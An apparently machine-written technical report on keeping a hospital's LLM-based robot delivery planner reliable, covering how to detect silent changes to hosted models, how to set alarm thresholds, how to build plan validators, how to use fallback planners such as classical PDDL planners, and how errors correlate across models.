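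The survey found no suspected change on 160 of the 189 endpoints, including all 19 from OpenAI, which is good evidence that not every pinned model drifts. However, the OpenAI result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of one change per endpoint every 2.3 years, and the strict rule would have missed small changes.

Three studies from 2026 suggest that changes do sometimes reach models under fixed names:

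- *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` showed a strong effect in May and none in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. But all eight June runs gave exactly zero, which a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce.
- *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a change under a fixed Claude 4.6 identifier. One component of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed the same, and the model's use of reasoning also changed. A change in the serving stack could explain this.
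- *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) questioned Claude Sonnet 5 daily through its chat interface. On six of 29 days, the model gave a different date for the end of its training data and wrote comments about 16% longer. A permutation test over all 475,020 ways to choose six of the 29 days made chance a very unlikely explanation for the longer comments. The chat service may differ from the API, but the case shows that a change can come and go within days.

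No provider confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes in the survey. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of them, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish new weights from a new chip or show whether a change affects plans.

The method also works only where the API returns logprobs. In the survey's check of OpenRouter, 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) returned them. Newer models often don't return them. The forum post *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an OpenAI error message that rules out logprobs for reasoning models, and J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The survey's examples of models with logprobs include none from Anthropic, so the hospital probably needs a method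 that works from text.

### Detecting changes from text alone

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, compares answers position by position. Suppose two answers from the same week have the same token in 30 of 50 positions on average, while two answers from different weeks match in 24. The distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. If answers from different weeks also matched in 30 positions, the distance would be zero. This distance is a simple case of maximum mean discrepancy, and a permutation test again shows whether it is larger than chance would explain.

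With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against deliberate alterations, such as storing the weights in fewer bits. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to compare 31 commercial endpoints with Meta's published Llama weights and found that 11 differed. Each audit cost less than $1. However, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power against smaller models with weights stored in fewer bits stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, its false-alarm rate.

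*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by finding prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these "border inputs" its output varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it returns the same token every time.

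To find border inputs, the auditor sends many random one-token prompts three times each and keeps the ones whose answers differ. The auditor then collects fifty more answers to each as a baseline. Each later check needs only three answers to each of five border inputs. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three samples will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand.

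This method scored 0.9 on an extended version of the same benchmark and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while Model Equality Testing scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect from one Mistral model to an entirely different one. None of the logprob survey's findings had confirmation this strong.

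Border inputs need a temperature at or near zero, but the hospital's pinned model rejects any temperature setting. The method in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement. It sends 800 short requests per check, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares the sets from two checks. In controlled tests, a change of model, number format or serving software triggered an alarm at the next check, while a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. In December 2025 the system flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

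For a planner, the most relevant text-free signal is probably the model's choice of tools. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job under different names and records how often it chooses each one. The hospital could offer `send_robot`, `dispatch_unit` and `start_delivery`. If the model chose them 80%, 15% and 5% of the time in March and 55%, 40% and 5% in June, the squared differences would sum to 0.125, and a permutation test would show whether chance could explain the change.

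With 20 such questions and 50 answers to each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself. Extra instructions that a hosting company adds to the prompt are a common source of false alarms. In 15 trials with added instructions but unchanged weights, the tool test wrongly reported a different model once, while Model Equality Testing did so ten times. Each audit cost well under $1. But Wang and colleagues mostly compared different models, so a small update to one model may be harder to detect.

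These methods are weak against faults that affect only some requests. The tool test missed a substitute model that answered half of the requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that Model Equality Testing and another text test had no power to detect a substitute that answered 10% of 200 requests. Its own method usually detected this, but it needs the probability that the claimed model would write each answer, which a customer cannot calculate for a closed model. At the initial 0.8% rate of Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, a probe sending one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, too rarely to noticeably shift an average.

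### An alarm for the hospital's planner

No single method is enough, so the hospital should combine three kinds of monitoring and keep checking the model name in every response.

| What the hospital monitors | How often | What it detects best |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 20 short tool-choice questions | Hourly | A different model or a large change in serving |
| Results on 20 planning tasks | Daily | Worse plans |
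| Validator rejections, retries, plan length and other live signals | Every plan | Rare faults and problems with current orders |

An hourly probe that asks each of the 20 questions once collects 24 answers per question each day. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 25 answers to each of 20 questions distinguished 99.84% of model pairs. At less than $1 per 1,000 requests, the probe would cost at most about $175 a year, though a more expensive model would raise this. The probe should use the same provider, model name and reasoning effort as the planner.

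If the software compares the last 24 hours with the baseline every hour, it runs 8,760 tests a year. At a 1% threshold, about 88 of these tests would raise an alarm even if the model had not changed, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports the same problem in an experiment where a standard test with a 5% threshold was rerun at each new observation. The test eventually raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

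| Rule | Expected false alarms a year | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly test at 1% | 88 | Staff stop responding |
| Daily test at 1% | 4 | Adds up to a day's delay |
| Hourly test at 0.01% | 0.9 | Misses more small changes |
| Hourly test at 1%, then a second test at 1% on new answers | 0.9 | Needs extra requests after each first alarm |

The last rule suits the hospital best. The second test must use newly collected answers, because two successive hourly tests share 23 of their 24 hours of data and will often produce the same error. It should also use a separate part of the baseline, since an unusual baseline could distort both results. The strict 0.01% rule also takes more computation, because a permutation test needs well over 10,000 shuffles to measure such small *p*-values.

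Requiring a minimum difference would prevent alarms about trivial changes. In their 23-day study, Chauvin and colleagues also required a change to last four days. That rule is sensible for research but too slow here, because robots would carry out 192 plans in those four days.

The engineers should also test the alarm by briefly sending the probe to another model. A monitor that shows no change is reassuring only if they know which changes it can detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that earlier studies of drift did not state their detection limits.

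The 20 daily planning tasks should come from the regression suite and include only those the planner almost always solves, so that each failure is evidence of a change. If every task normally succeeds 99% of the time, an alarm set at three failures in one day will go off by chance about once in three years. If the success rate falls to 85%, the chance of an alarm is about 60% each day. The engineers should also keep the results for each task, because one task that fails three days in a row won't trigger the alarm by itself but clearly needs attention.

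**Live signals.** Ordinary monitoring of server errors misses most of the changes that matter here. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classifies silent provider updates as failures that do not raise the error rate, and recommends monitoring the length of outputs and measures of task quality instead. The hospital already records the data it needs:

| Signal | One possible cause of a change |
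|---|---|
| Validator rejections, counted by rule | The model has started to ignore a constraint |
| Retries per accepted plan | The model makes more mistakes but corrects them |
| Steps per plan | The model has stopped combining trips |
| Unreadable replies and refusals | A new output format or a stricter safety filter |
| Delay and output tokens | A different default for reasoning effort |
| Calls to each tool | The model asks pharmacists for more confirmations |

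For a planner that chooses one action at a time, the software should count these signals at each step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that 21% of its agents' runs contained replies that software could not read as valid actions. Such replies were more common in longer runs. Checking each step can reveal these problems before the whole job fails.

Staff will want to look at live signals at any time, so the alarm needs a test that stays valid however often they look. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) explains one such test, based on e-values, as a series of bets in a fair game. Suppose the validator normally rejects 4% of plans and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 12%. The test's score starts at 1. Each rejection multiplies it by 12/4, or 3, and each accepted plan multiplies it by 88/96, or about 0.92.

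If the rejection rate is still 4%, the score does not grow on average, because 0.04 × 3 + 0.96 × 88/96 = 1. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the rate has risen to 12%, the score reaches 100 after about 90 plans, or two days. Five rejections in a row would trigger the alarm.

The score shrinks during long periods without trouble, which would delay the next alarm, so the hospital should reset it to 1 every Monday. With 52 resets a year, the hospital can expect at most one false alarm about every two years. The calculation assumes rejections are independent, but a broken lift could cause several in a row without any change in the model.

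Live signals also change when the hospital's work changes. For example, a flu outbreak can lengthen plans because more wards order medicines. The probe's fixed questions help distinguish such causes from a change in the model.

If the hospital uses another language model as a judge to score its plans, that model can change too. Li proposes having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that people have also scored. Because the examples stay the same, a shift in the judge's scores suggests that the judge has changed. In Li's experiment, this method correctly identified a change of judge in all 60 runs. The hospital's validator doesn't need this check as long as its code stays the same.

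### When an alarm sounds

The first response should protect deliveries. Until the engineers know more, a pharmacist can approve every plan that includes medicines, and the hospital may have to use another planner if plans are unsafe. The engineers can then look for the cause:

1. Check the returned model name, the provider's status page and changelog, and the hospital's own recent updates.
2. Repeat the probe with new answers, and run each critical planning task several times.
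3. Send the probe to the same model through another cloud service, if the hospital has an earlier baseline for that service. A change on only one service points to its serving stack.
4. Compare recent plans with saved ones to find which wards, tools or constraints the change affects.
5. Send the provider the request IDs, times and a prompt that reproduces the problem.

The combination of signals narrows down the explanation:

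| Probe | Planning tasks | Live signals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Normal | Normal | A change that has not harmed the plans tested so far |
| Changed | Worse | Normal or worse | A change that harms plans |
| Normal | Normal | Worse | New kinds of order, or a problem with the hospital's data or robots |
| Normal | Worse | Normal or worse | A fault in only some requests, a change that affects only long prompts, or an update to the hospital's harness |

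If the hospital buys access through a reseller, another possible cause is that the reseller has lowered the reasoning effort. Zhang and colleagues test for this by sending each problem twice in random order, once at the effort the customer pays for and once at a lower setting. If the reseller treats both requests alike, each is equally likely to get the better answer. For six of the seven resellers they tested, the test could not confirm the paid effort on at least one model. This does not prove cheating, because only 20 of 27 models showed a clear enough difference between settings for the test to work.

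This comparison needs no old baseline, which could be out of date. For one model and one set of problems, Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between two effort settings ranged from 0.07 to 0.26 across four dates. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which studied a dated GPT-4.1 snapshot, proposes judging such variation against how much the same model changes within five weeks.

The hospital should adopt a new baseline only after the changed model has passed the full regression suite. The system by Leshin and colleagues replaces its baseline automatically after each detected change, which suits a public record of many endpoints. At the hospital, automatic replacement could let small changes add up to a much worse planner. The engineers should therefore keep the baseline from the day they approved the planner and continue to compare new answers with it.

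## Fallback planners and when to switch to them

After an alarm, the engineers may need days to find the cause, but ward 4 needs its insulin within half an hour. A fallback planner takes over when the main planner fails its checks or the hospital can no longer trust it. The fallback can be another language model, a different kind of program or a person.

| Fallback | What it protects against | Main cost | How it fails |
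|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | Regressions in the new weights | Old prompts and settings to maintain | Shares the provider's serving stack; the provider retires it |
| Another provider's model | An outage, fault or retirement at the first provider | A second set of prompts and tests | Makes some of the same mistakes; can also change silently |
| Open model on the hospital's computers | Changes by any provider | Hardware and staff | A small model makes more invalid plans |
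| Classical planner | Changes in any language model | A specialist to write the formal description | Finds no plan in time, or follows a wrong description |
| Library of approved plans | Changes in any language model | Staff time to write and review plans | No stored plan fits the situation |
| A person | Situations nobody programmed for | Salaries and delay | Too many requests arrive at once |
| Safe stop | Further harm by the robots | Late deliveries | A stopped robot blocks a corridor, or a medicine gets warm |

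The first two fallbacks are the easiest to set up, because the hospital already has software that calls a hosted model. But an earlier snapshot protects against little besides new weights, since other faults can affect several of a provider's models at once, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

An open model that fits on modest hardware may plan noticeably worse than a hosted one. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) tested models that plan sequences of tool calls. After one repair attempt, the open model gpt-oss-20b still ended 23% of its turns with an invalid plan, compared with 19% for Qwen3-32B, also open, and 4% for the hosted GPT-5 mini. The paper's own search-based planner found no plan or reached its limit in 11% of turns. This is safer than producing a wrong plan, because software can always detect that a plan is missing.

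A library of reviewed plans works best for short, urgent jobs. If the hospital has 12 wards, it could keep 12 plans, each for sending one robot from the pharmacy to a different ward, with a blank for the medicine. These plans would not help with a busy morning's linen, meals and samples.

### People and safe stops

A person can handle an unusual case well but may not be able to handle 50 at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day. The cars treat such signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), these requests spiked, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called this an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025)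 and argued that Waymo should have suspended the service earlier.

Suppose one pharmacist covers three hospitals at night, and each hospital needs a round of deliveries planned every half hour. If the hosted model that all three use fails, and planning a round by hand takes 15 minutes, the pharmacist has 45 minutes of work every half hour. After four hours, the pharmacist is two hours behind. Each hospital should therefore decide in advance which deliveries a person will plan and which can wait.

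The Waymo case also shows that stopping is not always safe. A robot that stops where it is may block a lift or a fire door. It needs specific instructions for stopping safely, such as leaving the lift, going to the nearest parking bay, keeping the medicine box locked and reporting what is inside.

### Why the switch needs a validator

Without a validator, the hospital's software can switch to the fallback planner only when it gets an error, a timeout or an unreadable reply. It would not switch if it received a readable plan that sends insulin to the wrong ward.

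*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) describes software for restoring power on electricity networks. It switches to a fixed procedure if a model call fails, returns no text or invalid JSON, selects an option that does not exist, or proposes an action outside the permitted set. These triggers do not detect a poor choice that is permitted. The fixed procedure chooses between candidate plans by scoring them. A plan's score rises with the amount of power restored and the number of critical users reconnected, and falls with each breach of a voltage or line limit.

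A language model is a risky substitute for a validator. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an older test in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for stacking blocks. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. A system that switched to its fallback planner only when GPT-4 rejected a plan would have switched eight times, once unnecessarily, and let 38 invalid plans go ahead. Newer models may judge better, but the provider could also change the judge without notice.

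The validator should at least check that each action is possible when the robot reaches it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that impossible actions were the most frequent failure in the four models it tested. The models also rarely recognised problems that had no solution. If every route to ward 4 is closed, a retry wastes time, so the software should call a porter.

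### LLM-Modulo: the model proposes and other software decides

Kambhampati and colleagues built a whole design, LLM-Modulo, around this division of labour:

1. The language model proposes a plan and converts it into the formats that the checkers need.
2. "Hard" critics check correctness, including the order of actions, timing and resources. A plan validator is one such critic.
3. "Soft" critics judge style and preferences. A language model can do this job, because no guarantee depends on it.
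4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system can carry it out.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

The critics' feedback can be a bare rejection, one error, a full list of errors or a suggested repair. People help write the formal rules and clarify the request, but they do not coach the model through each attempt. That would take too much of their time, and they might unknowingly lead the model to the answer. For the same reasons, a pharmacist at 3 a.m. should approve the plan, reject it or write a new one rather than coach the model.

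Every accepted plan is correct according to the critics' rules, however bad the model is, but the design does not guarantee that the model will find such a plan. In tests reported in 2024, with a validator and up to 15 rounds of feedback, the success rate was 82% on block stacking and 70% on logistics. It was only about 10% when the names of the blocks and actions were disguised. Current models plan far better, but the guarantee works in the same way.

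If the provider's change makes the model worse, this loop mostly becomes slower or returns fewer plans. That is much safer than sending bad plans to robots, but it can hide the decline. In the block-stacking test that Samani and Atkeson describe, only 40 of GPT-4's 100 first attempts were valid, yet the loop ended with 88 valid plans. The hospital's records of failed attempts will reveal the decline, and a limit on the number of rounds triggers the fallback before the insulin is late if the model keeps failing.

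### When the formal description is wrong

A validator checks plans against a description of the hospital, and that description can be wrong. Here is a possible PDDL definition of a handover:

```lisp
(:action hand_over
  :parameters (?r - robot ?i - item ?w - ward)
  :precondition (and (at ?r ?w) (carrying ?r ?i))
  :effect (and (delivered ?i ?w)
               (not (carrying ?r ?i))))
```

The definition requires the robot to be at the ward with the item but does not require a nurse to be there, so a plan that leaves insulin at an unattended desk would pass every check. Switching to a classical planner that used the same file would not fix this.

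Contradictions are easier to find than omissions like the missing nurse. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) warns that language models can write PDDL with correct syntax but contradictory logic, which then fails when the program runs. Leaving out the nurse causes no such failure because the description is still consistent.

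Separate checks can also miss an error in how the parts fit together. *VReAct* (2026) describes a question that its system never answered correctly, although each partial answer passed its check. At the hospital, two plans made half an hour apart could each be valid on its own but rely on the same cold box.

The best defence is probably to have nurses review the rules, written in plain English, and to test the validator on plans staff already know are good or bad. The software should also compare the expected result of each step with what the robot reports. If R2 waits at an empty desk, engineers can use that report to find the condition they forgot.

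### Planning through formal descriptions

La Malfa and colleagues add a repair loop to the translation of requests into PDDL. A model first turns an English request into structured data and then into PDDL files. A classical planner attempts the problem, and a validator logs any errors. An orchestrating model reads the log and chooses a specialised prompt to repair the syntax, check the timing or look for missing constraints. It can also write a new prompt for an unusual problem. After up to four rounds of repair, the system translates the finished plan back into English.

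On four sets of problems from PlanBench, a standard collection of planning tests, the method raised GPT-5-mini's average success from 76.6% to 91.6%. The spread between the four sets fell from 23.2 points to 1.6, so success depended much less on the kind of problem.

The method also made different models perform more alike. Planning directly, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% on these sets and Gemini 3 Flash about 98%. With the formal method, both averaged about 98%. A planner that works about equally well with two such different models should be less sensitive to an update of either, but this evidence is indirect because the researchers did not test updates. GPT-5.4's direct score is also oddly low compared with GPT-5-mini's, so its settings may explain part of the gap.

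On hard versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the method reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 78% to 20%. It also did not clearly help GPT-5.4 on scheduling problems with many constraints. A language model scored the answers, and when it scored the same results three times, the success rate for one task varied by as much as 12 points.

The system still needs a hosted model for every new request. The hospital can avoid this for routine deliveries, because its database already holds the stock, the orders and the robots' positions. A specialist writes the PDDL domain file once, nurses review the rules, and ordinary code writes a new problem file every half hour. The classical planner then works without a language model. Staff would have to enter unusual requests in a form, since the planner cannot read free text.

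### Rules written and checked in advance

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model even earlier, to write a list of general rules for a family of situations, such as buildings with different maps. The first rule in the list that permits any action determines what the robot may do. One rule permits any move that brings the robot closer to its goal without hitting a wall, meeting a moving obstacle or risking a slip into the obstacle's path.

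Before each run, PRISM, a program called a probabilistic model checker, calculates the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement. In the main test, a move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and slipped to one side or the other 30% of the time. One requirement was to reach each goal with a probability of at least 80%. The system then has four choices:

- It keeps the current rules if they pass on the new map.
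- It switches to another stored list that passes.
- If none passes, it asks the language model for a new list and sends back details of the worst failures.
- If the new list also fails, it postpones the run.

In the paper's example, one list reached 79.3% on a new map, just below the limit. The system rejected it and generated another, which reached 82.2%.

Rules written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on about 90% of the new maps. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while generating a new one, the only step that depends on the provider, took 808 seconds. Stored rules were enough for about 85% of the runs in three hand-picked sequences and about 95% in random sequences.

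The guarantee holds only if the mathematical model of the environment is exact. If a real robot slips more often than it does in the model, the calculated probability is wrong. The researchers also wrote the rules' vocabulary by hand, including terms such as "closer" and "risky". On a version of the game Pac-Man, no rule list passed for games longer than 20 steps, and all 13 attempts to generate a new list during the sequences of runs failed.

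The hospital could use this method for a narrow task, such as moving one robot safely through a corridor. For insulin, it would need much stricter limits than 80%. A full schedule with three robots, changing stock and dozens of orders may be too large for the model checker, so the classical planner is the more practical first fallback.

### When both planners fail

If two planners each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of tasks. In practice, a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for joint failure, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates and *ρ* is the correlation between failures:

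*P*(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two planners each fail on 10% of tasks and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%, of tasks. The fallback runs only after the main planner has failed, and it fails on 55% of those tasks, although its overall failure rate is 10%.

| Fallback's overall failure rate | Correlation | Both fail | Fallback's failure rate when the main planner has failed |
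|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 42% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% | 29% |

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read from the internal numbers of 15 open models whether each model treated a claim as true. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within a family), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs, so a different brand name is a poor guide to how well two models complement each other.

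*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often hosted and open models gave wrong answers to the same questions. Among 15 models, the average correlation between errors was 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set, and only slightly higher for models from the same provider. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). In another test, all 18 models failed on the same five of 63 programming problems (7.9%).

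The form of the question also mattered. At least one model got each of 79 science questions right when they were multiple-choice, but all the models failed on ten when they had to write their own answers. Planning is more like writing an answer than choosing one, so even with more language models, there may be some deliveries that none of them can plan. However, none of these experiments measured planning.

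The hospital can calculate the correlation from its own regression suite. In the earlier upgrade example, the old version failed 20 of 200 tasks and the new one failed 24, including ten that the old one also failed, which gives a correlation of about 0.39. If the old version were the fallback, it would fail on ten of the 24 tasks where the hospital needed it. A classical planner's failures may correlate less with the new version's, because it works differently and was strong in some domains where language models were weak.

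Agreement between two models is also poor evidence that a plan is right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. A plan can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so the 60% figure does not apply directly to plans, but two models could still make the same mistake about an ambiguous order.

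Some causes of failure affect every planner. For example, if the stock database still lists ten units of insulin that a nurse has already taken, a hosted model, a classical planner and a pharmacist will all plan a useless trip.

### The case against fallbacks

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, almost never uses fallbacks in its own services. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why with an Amazon failure from around 2001. The shopping website kept delivery times in a cache, a fast temporary store on each web server. If the cache failed, the server queried the main database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The flood of requests locked up the database, took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see delivery times.

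AWS argues that engineers rarely test fallback code under realistic conditions, so its faults appear when the service is already having problems. It prefers to make the main system more reliable, store necessary data in advance, or run both the main and fallback systems all the time.

The hospital cannot fully follow the first suggestion because it does not control the hosted model. It can follow the other two by keeping the classical planner and approved plans on its own computers and using them regularly.

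AWS also asks why engineers don't use the fallback all the time if it is more reliable. If the classical planner handles routine deliveries well, the hospital should consider making it the main planner and using the hosted model only for free-text requests. Kambhampati and colleagues note that a classical planner can use orders of magnitude fewer resources on problems it can solve.

### A switching rule for the hospital

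The classical planner is the best first fallback for this hospital, with the approved single-trip plans and staff as later fallbacks. The software must switch early enough to leave time for them. Suppose insulin must arrive within 30 minutes. Loading and travel take 14 minutes, a pharmacist may need eight to approve a fallback plan, the classical planner needs one, and the hospital keeps three in reserve. That leaves four minutes for the hosted model, enough for two attempts of two minutes each.

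| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| No valid plan after two attempts or four minutes | The classical planner makes this plan, and the hosted model gets the next one |
| The same failure in three half-hours running | The classical planner takes over |
| The response gives an unexpected model name, or none | The classical planner takes over |
| The alarm for validator rejections sounds | The classical planner takes over |
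| The probe confirms a change and the daily planning tasks get worse | The classical planner takes over |
| The probe confirms a change but the planning tasks are normal | The hosted model continues, and a pharmacist approves every plan with medicines |
| A medicine reaches the wrong ward, or a robot breaks a safety rule | The robots stop safely, and the classical planner takes over after staff have checked them |
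| The classical planner finds no valid plan within a minute | Staff use approved single-trip plans or carry urgent items themselves, and the other robots park |

After a wrong delivery, a pharmacist should also check every destination by hand until the engineers have corrected the validator. The validator missed the first mistake and could miss the same one in a fallback plan.

If the hosted model merely fails to produce the next plan, the robots can finish the current one, because it has already passed its checks. If the hospital no longer trusts the current plan, the software stops sending new steps, and each robot parks after completing any handover it has started and leaving any lift it is in.

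The fallback then starts from the positions and loads the robots report, because the old plan may not match them. If R2 is outside the lift with ten units of insulin, the new problem file records that state and sets the goal of delivering those units to ward 4. The file must leave out orders that have already arrived. If the language model was choosing one action at a time, the engineers also need to write its important intentions into the goals, such as keeping a robot with a cold box free, because the classical planner cannot use the model's earlier reasoning.

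When the software switches to the fallback planner, it should alert the pharmacist on duty, the porters and the on-call engineer, and list the trigger, the time and the location of every medicine in transit. It should also notify any ward whose delivery will be late. If the trigger points to the hosted model, the engineer should send the provider the request IDs.

**Restoring the main planner.** One good answer from the hosted model is not enough to justify switching back, because an intermittent fault could make the service alternate between planners. The engineers look for the cause and run the full regression suite. The hosted model then makes 144 plans over three days while the classical planner controls the robots. If the validator normally rejects 4% of plans, the engineers can allow up to 11 rejections. An unchanged planner would pass this test about 99% of the time, while one with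 a 12% rejection rate would pass about 6% of the time. An engineer and the pharmacist then approve the return, which begins with linen and meals.

**Exercising the fallback.** The classical planner should plan every half hour, even when the robots don't use the result, and the validator should check each plan. The classical planner should also control the robots for one four-hour shift a week, so that they follow about 416 of its plans a year. Samani and Atkeson likewise recommend sending some work to every alternative, because a system gets no information about planners it never uses.

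Once a month, the engineers can test the switch by feeding the software a broken reply and a plan with the wrong destination. The staff should also practice every three months, including some nights, by running deliveries without any planner and recording how many urgent orders they can handle in an hour. The hospital can then work out how many robots' work the staff can take over before it has to postpone deliveries.
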